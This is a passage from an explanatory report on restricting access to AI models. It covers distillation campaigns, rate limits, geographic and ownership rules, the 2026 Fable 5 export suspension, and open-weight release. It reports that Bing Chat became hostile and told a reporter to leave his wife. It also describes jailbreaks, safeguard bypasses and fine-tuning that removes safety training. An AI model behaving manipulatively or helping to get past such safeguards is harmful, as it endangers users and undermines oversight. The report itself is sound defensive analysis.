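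The best evidence of how weak that link can be comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can also do it without permission, but needs an enormous number of answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

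The accounts came largely through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. Accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each across the campaigns, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic's September report attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. The report gives enough detail on three campaigns to estimate usage per account.

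| Campaign | Volume | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million exchanges a day | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 requests in 20 days | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding its own customers' requests | Almost 300,000 requests in 10 days | 5,380 | About 6 |

Alibaba would have needed 60,000 accounts to keep up its peak volume under a limit of 50 exchanges a day. The same limit would not have affected the average account in the other two campaigns, but it would have stopped many honest programmers, whose coding tools can make hundreds of requests a day.

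Anthropic has a commercial interest in this subject, since the companies it accuses are competitors. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, have given a similar account, though they may have drawn partly on the AI companies' own data. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) advises developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit, and for subscriptions whose use is out of proportion to their price. Limits can therefore help developers detect abuse, since few honest customers reach them on their first day.

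The agencies also want AI companies to compare what they see, because the campaigns spread their requests over several companies' models. Each company can count only the requests it receives, so someone who stays under the limit at four companies gets four allowances.

Banning accounts one at a time achieved little. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all of that organisation's accounts together. It can also require suspicious accounts to complete an identity check, and it bans those that fail.

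Results have since been much better. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences, including tighter limits, had cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese-language news report on the same work, says that accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning now get stricter usage limits. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, if that safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than one harmless request in a thousand.

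A limit that tightens after suspicious behaviour is much better than a low limit for everybody, since most honest users will never encounter it. The rest of the gain probably came from other changes. Anthropic made Claude's reasoning harder to access and trained classifiers to block attempts to extract it. According to 许, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Giving distillers answers that are less useful makes each account less valuable to them, however many they have.

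Fast bans help too, because a rate limit and a fast ban together cap an account's total use, which neither does alone. Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts by October, some of them within two hours of an attack starting. At the pace of Alibaba's busiest day, an account makes about 70 exchanges in two hours, so if Anthropic could ban every account that quickly, collecting 151 million exchanges would take about two million accounts.

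The defences also cost Anthropic money, because distillers pay for what they use. The company said it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of their traffic. Developers with weaker finances may be slower to refuse them.

### What a ban costs an attacker

Even when a banned user can return, the ban delays them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* uses such delays to estimate risk. It considers hypothetical novices with less than $30,000 who want to make a dangerous pathogen. Some would give up after a few weeks and others would continue for months, so any delay reduces the number who finish.

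Suppose someone needs r answers from the model and can use Q of them a day. Without safeguards, this takes r/Q days. If refusals and bans cost another E days, then:

chance of success after r/Q + E days with safeguards = chance after r/Q days without them

For example, a novice who needs 90 answers and can use three a day would take 30 days. If five bans cost ten days each, the same progress takes 80 days. If 40 in every 100 such people would persist for 30 days but only ten would persist for 80, the bans have cut the number who get that far by three-quarters. (These figures are invented.)

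A developer can estimate E by paying a team of testers to attack its safeguards. In the researchers' design, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds time to their score, because actually banning them would interrupt their search for weaknesses. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

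In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, experts judge that a novice attempting misuse gains nothing from more than three answers a day, since the rest of the work happens away from the computer. A daily cap would therefore slow the novice only if it allowed fewer than three useful answers. Finding and fixing the weakness they are exploiting is more effective. If the developer does this within 24 hours, the novice gets about three answers before having to find another weakness.

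Slow projects also give the developer time to respond. The researchers assume that the developer can correct a problem within a month, and they test this by simulating the worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level because the attackers still have months of work to do, so the developer could restrict access in time.

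This reasoning is reasonable for lone novices but doesn't apply to the distillation campaigns. A company with thousands of spare accounts loses almost no time when it loses one, so E is close to zero. The reasoning also doesn't work for fast attacks. Anthropic describes a data thief who used Claude to go from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The researchers leave open the problem of harms that happen this quickly, and of harms that need only a few requests.

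### Limits on long conversations

Microsoft limited use of Bing Chat in February 2023 for a different reason. The chatbot, which was built on an OpenAI model and had just been added to Microsoft's search engine, became hostile or strangely emotional in long conversations. It told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies outside its intended tone.

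A chatbot of this kind rereads the conversation before each reply. As the conversation grows, the developer's original instructions make up less of that text and the chatbot's own replies make up more. A model that has started to argue therefore tends to keep arguing.

On February 17, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its answer as one turn. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic and the chatbot lost the earlier conversation. Microsoft said that the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

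The session limit mainly reduced the chance of a bad reply per use, by keeping conversations short, where the model behaved better. Opening extra accounts would not have weakened this effect, because a new account also starts with a new conversation. A conversation limit is therefore unusually robust, but only against faults that need a long conversation to appear.

Microsoft relaxed the limits within days. On February 21 it raised them to six turns per session and 60 per day, and by June they had reached 30 and 300. The steps resembled a staged rollout that increased conversation length instead of the number of users. The original limit also cut off people using the chatbot for long, harmless tasks, but Microsoft could loosen it as the system improved.

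Families sued Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters, over the suicides of teenagers and other harm to children. They accused the company of encouraging an unhealthy attachment to its chatbots, a problem that a better-behaved model might not solve. On October 29, 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company planned to lower over those weeks.

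The two-hour limit was a step towards a ban. A gradual reduction makes sense for users who have become attached to a character, because losing it overnight could be distressing. But a time limit does little to protect a teenager in crisis from what a chatbot might say during the permitted two hours. Removing open-ended chat addresses both attachment and harmful replies for the users it covers, but it also takes the service away from teenagers who were using it harmlessly.

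Both measures depend on knowing who is under 18. The company said it would estimate ages with its own model and outside verification tools. Establishing a user's age requires less information than establishing their identity, but a wrong estimate either leaves a child with the adult service or locks an adult out of it.

Character.AI replaced open-ended chat for teenagers with interactive stories. In January 2026, the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits. Since that month, California has taken a milder approach by requiring operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Users can ignore the reminder, so it will probably help least those who already rely on the chatbot.

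### Limits set by computing capacity

Many of the limits users encounter exist because of cost and computing capacity, not safety. Running a large model takes scarce, expensive chips, and a provider charging a flat monthly fee would lose money on heavy users without caps.

The launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows the difference between limiting access to manage demand and limiting it to reduce misuse. Anthropic planned to include the model in its subscription plans for two weeks, then charge subscribers separately for it until there was enough capacity to include it again. It said this was because it expected demand to be very high and hard to predict. Customers who paid by use through the API had full access from the first day. Exempting anyone willing to pay more would have made little sense as a way to limit misuse. The launch's safety measures were its classifiers, which applied to both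 subscribers and API customers.

Limits of this kind reduce exposure while they last, but a developer shouldn't count on them in a risk assessment, because the people who set them are trying to remove them. For example, Anthropic raised Claude's usage limits when it agreed a deal with SpaceX for more computing capacity. A safety assessment that assumed the old limits would have needed revision then, even though the model and its users were the same.

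A single limit, such as a daily cap, can also both keep costs down and slow attackers. In that case, the developer should record the highest value that safety allows, so that the team adding new servers knows how far it can raise the limit without asking anyone else.

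## Limits by country, nationality and ownership

A geographic limit reduces risk only as far as it keeps out malicious users in the barred places, unlike a usage cap, which applies equally wherever an account's owner lives.

How well such a limit has to work depends on its purpose. Keeping a capability away from adversaries, such as a hostile state's hackers, is the hardest, because they have strong reason to try to get in and a single group that succeeds can defeat the purpose. Obeying local law is easier, because if a company makes a serious effort to block a feature where it is illegal, a few residents who get around the block probably won't put the company in breach. A developer that is only testing a product in one market can tolerate even more people getting around the limit, since a few outsiders won't spoil the trial.

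Releasing a model in one country first is a form of staged rollout, but that country's users aren't a random sample of the world's. A month without problems in the United States is poor evidence about how a model will handle requests in Hindi. A country limit can also serve more than one purpose. Google opened its chatbot Bard in the US and Britain in March 2023 but didn't release it in the European Union until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information.

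### What a developer can check

| Check | What it establishes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Network (IP) address | Roughly where the connection joins the internet | A virtual private network (VPN) makes the user appear to be elsewhere |
| Billing country | Where a bank issued the payment card | A reseller pays with its own card, and free accounts have no card |
| Phone number | Which country the number belongs to | People can rent a foreign number to receive one code |
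| Company ownership | Who holds the shares on paper | Owners use shell companies, or stay just under the threshold |
| Citizenship | Which country issued a passport | One person passes the check and another uses the account |

The first three checks are cheap and take seconds, but none of them establishes nationality. A French student in Boston has an American network address and probably an American phone number and bank card.

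Combining location checks on a user's payment card, phone number and internet connection helps less than it seems to, because a reseller can defeat all three at once by supplying a ready-made account with a foreign card, number and connection.

An identity document is harder to fake, but it may not show nationality either. Anthropic's *Identity verification* accepts a driver's licence as well as a passport. A licence is enough to establish who someone is, but many countries issue licences to foreign residents. Even after the check, a user can be banned for creating an account from an unsupported location, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

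If half of the base case's 100 malicious users are in barred places and 80% of those still get in, the limit keeps out ten people and reduces expected successes only from 63 to 57. A perfect block would reduce expected successes to 32. The real reduction from the imperfect limit is probably smaller than six, because the ten who give up when blocked are likely to be the least capable.

Honest users have less reason than malicious ones to evade a block. If, to use invented figures again, the barred places contain a million honest users and only 20% find a way in, 800,000 people lose access, or roughly 127,000 for each success prevented. The limit would shut out far fewer honest users per success prevented if nearly all the malicious users were in a place with few honest ones.

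### Grok and local law

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in underwear or undressed. On January 9, xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of users, and those who remained had payment details on file, but subscribers could still make the same pictures. The British prime minister's office objected that xAI had turned making unlawful images into a premium service, and the European Commission considered it irrelevant whether the users paid.

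On January 14, X announced two further restrictions. Grok's account would stop editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, for all users, and X would block people from generating such pictures where that is illegal. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened a formal investigation two days earlier. It welcomed the change but kept the investigation open, and the Commission began its own later that month.

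This kind of block checks where the user is, but the person harmed may be somewhere else. Someone in a country without such a law could still generate a picture of a woman in London and post it where her colleagues would see it. The ban on editing protects her better because it applies to everyone. Blocking by jurisdiction makes more sense when the harm falls on the user, as it mostly does with gambling.

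### Who owns the customer

Anthropic had long refused service in China and some other countries, but companies based there could still use Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic ended that access on September 4, 2025, with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*. The new rule bars any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. Anthropic argued that such companies can be forced to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate.

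An ownership rule has to specify whether it counts indirect ownership by multiplying stakes or by tracing control. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Dublin. Multiplying the stakes gives the Beijing company 36% of the Dublin firm, which is below the ownership threshold. But the Beijing company can outvote the holding company's other shareholders, and the holding company can outvote the Dublin firm's, so the Beijing company controls the Dublin firm. Whoever applies the rule needs accurate ownership records for every company in the chain.

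The rule works best on companies that have something to lose by lying. A law-abiding subsidiary will stop using Claude, even for harmless tasks such as translating invoices, while a company willing to hide behind resellers can keep using it. Distillation continued in 2026, and Anthropic attributed the largest campaign to Alibaba, a firm the rule was expected to affect. The rule still gives Anthropic clear grounds to close an account once it has traced the owner.

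The US government has since adopted a similar test for computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories have to investigate their customers' ownership.

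Checking where a data centre's large customers are headquartered is more workable than checking each person's nationality. A data centre has far fewer large customers than a chatbot has users, and a company's headquarters changes less often than its staff. The data centre's operator also has time to read a customer's corporate records before signing a contract.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

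In June 2026, the US government imposed a nationality limit on two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and, on the same day, Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners.

That Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that his company's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow.

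The two sides describe these calls differently. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had heard nothing earlier about a national-security threat. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, quotes a White House official who said the government had spent hours begging the company to cooperate. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model.

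Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Formally, the letter required a licence for their access. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide within hours, but its older models stayed available.

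Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign network addresses would have missed foreign nationals in the US. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the export rules count lawful permanent residents as US persons, so checking passports alone would have shut out some people the order allowed.

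Even a perfect check at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a company may also access a model through an API, an internal tool or an autonomous agent. If a Canadian engineer and her American colleague use the same coding tool, their requests may both reach Anthropic under the company's API key.

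A check can also reduce risk but still fail to satisfy an order. If half of the base case's 10 million users were foreign nationals and a check caught 99% of them, 50,000 would get in. Any one of them might have put Anthropic in breach of the order.

### What the government was worried about

The government has never published a full account of its reasons. Anthropic says that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5.

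Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quotes a source who said there was also a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group this was or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reported that he also said other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to.

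Anthropic then tested whether Fable 5 had given Amazon anything new. It found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.7, has published that model's weights, so an order that stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 couldn't keep this particular ability from anyone who could run Kimi.

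Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the result has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw a copy of Amazon's findings, wrote that the prompts supported defensive work and did not involve mass exploitation, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The comparison covers only what Amazon demonstrated, whereas officials on June 12 had to judge what else the same technique might unlock. An administration official said no other model on the market matched Mythos.

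That uncertainty is the best argument for the order. Loveless explains in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that a fast, sweeping suspension lets a government stop the exports first and settle the technical questions later. This argument is reasonable for a few days, when a mistaken suspension is easier to reverse than a leaked capability. It is less convincing after two weeks, because by then Anthropic and the government had the report and could test the claims.

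### How access came back

The models returned in two steps. In a letter on June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in force. This letter was much easier to obey than the first because Anthropic only had to identify a customer's organisation, not each user's nationality.

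The government lifted all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company failed to do so or if circumstances changed.

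Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The classifier applies to all users, regardless of nationality. In practice, the order left Fable 5 with no users while Anthropic built the classifier.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export controls traditionally cover things that move, including software and technical information. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the US also counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 receives only an answer, and the weights stay on the server. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes access to a capability as the thing that crosses the border.

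The Commerce Department has previously advised against treating remote access as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

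The government could reply that access gradually transfers the technology, because users can distill the model. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument would succeed. Under the rules, giving a finished program to a foreign national in the US is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and considers the legal framework plausible on its face. He suggests that an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. But a control on dangerous answers would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, and whether they worked was the point in dispute.

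The order's breadth is harder to defend than its speed. One of the provisions it cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreign person in the world. Anthropic already barred use from within China. An order limited to the named countries could have built on the company's existing location and ownership checks. Some users can get around those checks, but a narrower order would have left the models running elsewhere.

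On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the evidence and asked whether other models, including ones with open weights, had the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Five days later, a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

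### The cost to users abroad

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. The nearly 80 signers of an earlier version argued that Anthropic's models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. They concluded that taking the best tools from defenders while attackers kept the alternatives would make everyone less safe. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* noted a report that some of the signers had warned about Mythos in April. Someone can consistently want tight control over Mythos and think that this order restricted the wrong people.

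The immediate damage was probably modest. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it yet, and Opus 4.8 still worked. Hospitals and companies in Britain lost a model they were testing, according to the MP Al Carns. Security teams in allied countries that had Mythos 5 lost more, because no public model offered the same help without the safeguards.

The lasting damage is to trust, because a hospital in Lyon that has done nothing wrong can still lose its model over a dispute in Washington about a jailbreak. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that AI was now infrastructure as essential as electricity, and that others could cut it off if they controlled it. Politicians in several European countries called for "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres under their own control.

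A government that bars foreign users too often or too broadly gives them a reason to move to systems it can't restrict. If other countries respond to American geographic limits by building their own models or running open ones, those limits will affect fewer people.

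## Exposure after model weights are released

People blocked from a hosted model by a geographic limit can often download another model and run it themselves. Staged rollout, vetting, usage caps and location checks have no effect on open weights, so a developer that publishes its weights has to do nearly all of its safety work before release.

### What a developer loses

People can usually download an open model without identifying themselves, so the developer doesn't know how many users the model has. The developer can still stage access before release, but release extends access from a known group to everyone, and the developer can't reverse that, whatever it learns afterwards. This was also true when OpenAI released each version of GPT-2.

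With open weights, prompts and answers stay on the user's own machine, so the developer has no logs to search. This removes the benefit of monitoring in the earlier example, where catching one failed attempt in a hundred cut expected successes from 63 to 9.

Vetting fails because one skilled user can remove a model's safeguards for everyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) describes four kinds of user, from ordinary people who run a model as it comes to organisations with resources like the developer's own. A professional team can remove a safeguard once and publish the altered model, which ordinary users can then download without knowing how to remove the safeguard themselves.

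The only cap on use is the cost of computing, which can be very low. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute had models attack a simulated company network. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $1,000 could afford 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM and 840 with DeepSeek. But DeepSeek didn't get as far into the network, so each of its runs is worth less.

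A licence can still exclude users in certain places. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, for example, doesn't cover people and companies based in the European Union. But the model files work just as well there, so the licence will mainly stop companies that have lawyers to review its terms.

A developer also cannot withdraw weights after releasing them, because it can delete its own copy from a website but not the copies that other people hold. Fixes may not reach every user either. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o for all its users in about a day, whereas a corrected open model reaches only those who choose to download it, and people exploiting the fault won't do so.

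In the base case, 100 malicious users make 1,000 attempts each, with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, and about 63 succeed. If releasing the weights lets them try as often as they like, nearly all 100 will eventually succeed, since 5,000 attempts each already give a 99.3% chance. That is only 1.6 times as many as before. The increase is far larger if the hosted model was well protected. If safeguards hold each attempt's chance of success to one in a million, the base case has 0.1 expected successes. If the developer published that model's weights and people trained the safeguards away, the number could rise to nearly 100, a thousandfold increase.

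The other numbers in the formula become guesses. If the model has between one million and 100 million users, there could be between ten and 1,000 successes. The malicious share is probably higher than for a hosted model, because people banned from hosted services have a reason to switch. The period of exposure also has no end. If 100 new malicious users take up the model every year, a hosted version retired after one year will have had 100 of them, while an open version will have had 500 after five years.

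The formula leaves out two limits on what people can do with released weights. If a model can't do some essential part of a task, more attempts won't help. The largest models are also hard to run at home. GLM-5.3, a later model from the developer of GLM-5.2, has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 320 gigabytes, many times the memory of a gaming graphics card.

Many people therefore use large open models through companies that host them. These hosts can keep logs, cap accounts and turn customers away, much as a developer can, but customers can move to a less careful host. The hardware barrier doesn't last long either. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

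### Estimating use from outside

Without user accounts to count, a developer has to estimate exposure from other evidence of use, most familiarly the number of downloads. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had been downloaded a billion times, and Alibaba reported 600 million downloads of its Qwen models by that September. But one download may serve a hobbyist who deletes the file the next day or a company with a million customers. Automated systems often inflate the count by downloading the same file repeatedly, and copies that people share privately don't appear in it.

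Alibaba also counted more than 170,000 models that others had built from Qwen. A derived model shows that somebody worked with the original, and a developer can search the public ones for versions that advertise a lack of safeguards. But many derived models are only compressed copies, and a criminal group has no reason to publish its own version. Tse and colleagues also note that derived models don't reliably keep the original's restrictions on use when people upload them again.

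Hosting companies can measure actual use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts traffic at one host, Fireworks, at more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That would be enough for 40 billion short answers of 1,000 tokens each, or for 400,000 of AISI's simulated network attacks, so it is a poor guide to how many people are involved. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, found that open models handled about a third of its tokens by late 2025. Neither figure includes people who run models on their own machines, whom no host can monitor.

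Internet scans find some of those machines. In January 2026 the security firms SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 exposed computers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for open models. Nearly half were set up to let the model use tools, so it could do more than write text. The scan lasted 293 days and many home internet addresses change, so it may have counted some machines more than once. It would also have missed computers behind a firewall, which is where a careful attacker would keep theirs.

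These measures err in different directions, so a developer can't simply add them up, and none gives the malicious share or the number of attempts per user. They are more useful for spotting changes. If downloads of a version without safeguards rise tenfold in a week, the developer can at least warn others. Tse and colleagues also suggest watching for abuse on similar hosted models, since criminals are probably trying the same things on open ones. That will miss any misuse that hosted safeguards prevent, which is the kind that an open release makes newly possible.

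### How well safeguards survive release

A developer that can't monitor or limit users depends on the safeguards it has trained into the weights, and current safeguards are weak. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. Methods that try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge often only hide it, and researchers have recovered such knowledge by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. A company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it retrains the model on harmless data.

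In recent tests, evaluators often did not need to retrain open models to get past their safeguards. AISI found that safeguards largely did not impede its work with these models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated requests. Britain and the United States jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and The Decoder reported that its safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations.

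Filtering the training data is more promising, because a user can't reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training several models of 6.9 billion parameters. They then attacked the models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of the removed material. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with safeguards added after training, and were no worse at unrelated tasks.

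Filtering dangerous information out of the training data reduces what a model can do, while refusals leave the capability in place. Unlimited attempts don't easily reverse the effect of filtering, but a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for instance through a search tool. The models in the study were also about a fiftieth of the size of GLM-5.3. Filtering probably suits biology better than cybersecurity, because a model trained without material on software flaws would be poor at fixing them.

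Tse and colleagues describe other methods, such as encrypting parameters so that the model runs only with an authorised key, or putting a dangerous ability in a separate module that the developer does not release. No one has yet shown that these methods work on models as large as the leading ones.

### The open-weight framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* came out in November 2026. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. They started from an earlier framework for frontier AI in general and looked for every measure that depends on the developer still controlling access. These included several of the main measures, such as identity checks, request filters, and oversight of where customers use the model.

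In the framework, Tse and colleagues assess risk on four dimensions. Three raise the risk: the settings in which people will run the model, the people who might misuse it, and what the model enables them to do. The fourth is society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three outpace the fourth. Tse and colleagues give no formula and recommend an overall judgement.

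Their one firm conclusion is that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Developers should also rate an open model by the most that a well-resourced user could get out of it through further training, not by how it behaves at release. This rating puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
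| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have modified | Publishes the weights, with documentation and some follow-up |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Restricts or stages access |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line", such as a set level of help with biological weapons | Suspends or postpones release |

Developers do most of the work before release. They decide what to leave out of the training data and estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. This difference tends to increase as models grow. Then they attack their own model by retraining it as a criminal would, and give auditors full access to the weights. They compare the results with what people can already do using other tools. If they later change the training data, the model's tools or the planned form of release, they retest the affected parts.

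In August 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and cybersecurity tasks. The resulting model still fell short of o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's High capability level, and OpenAI published the weights.

In the yellow zone, a developer can offer the model through its own servers while it decides whether to release the weights, admit vetted researchers, or let approved users download a copy. These options keep some of the benefits of openness, such as outside testing, but anyone who downloads the weights can leak them. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with 100. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a large language model, to approved researchers. About a week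 later, someone posted them on a public forum.

Tse and colleagues give Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners examined the model first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

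The delay gave the partners time to look for problems, but the resulting safeguards were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the result fits what AISI and others found with earlier open models.

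Under the framework, the quality of those refusals hardly matters, because a green-zone model has to be acceptable even after someone has removed them. In October, Epoch AI reported part of what GLM-5.3 can do without refusals. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, and did so for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. That seems hard to call broadly acceptable, although Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could reduce the danger by shipping its fixes faster.

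The framework also leaves out the risk that people lose control of an AI system, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. Evidence may well be thin, but, as the paper stresses elsewhere, nobody can retract an open model. A developer can switch off hosted agents that misbehave, but not an open model misbehaving on other people's computers.

### How long limits on closed models matter

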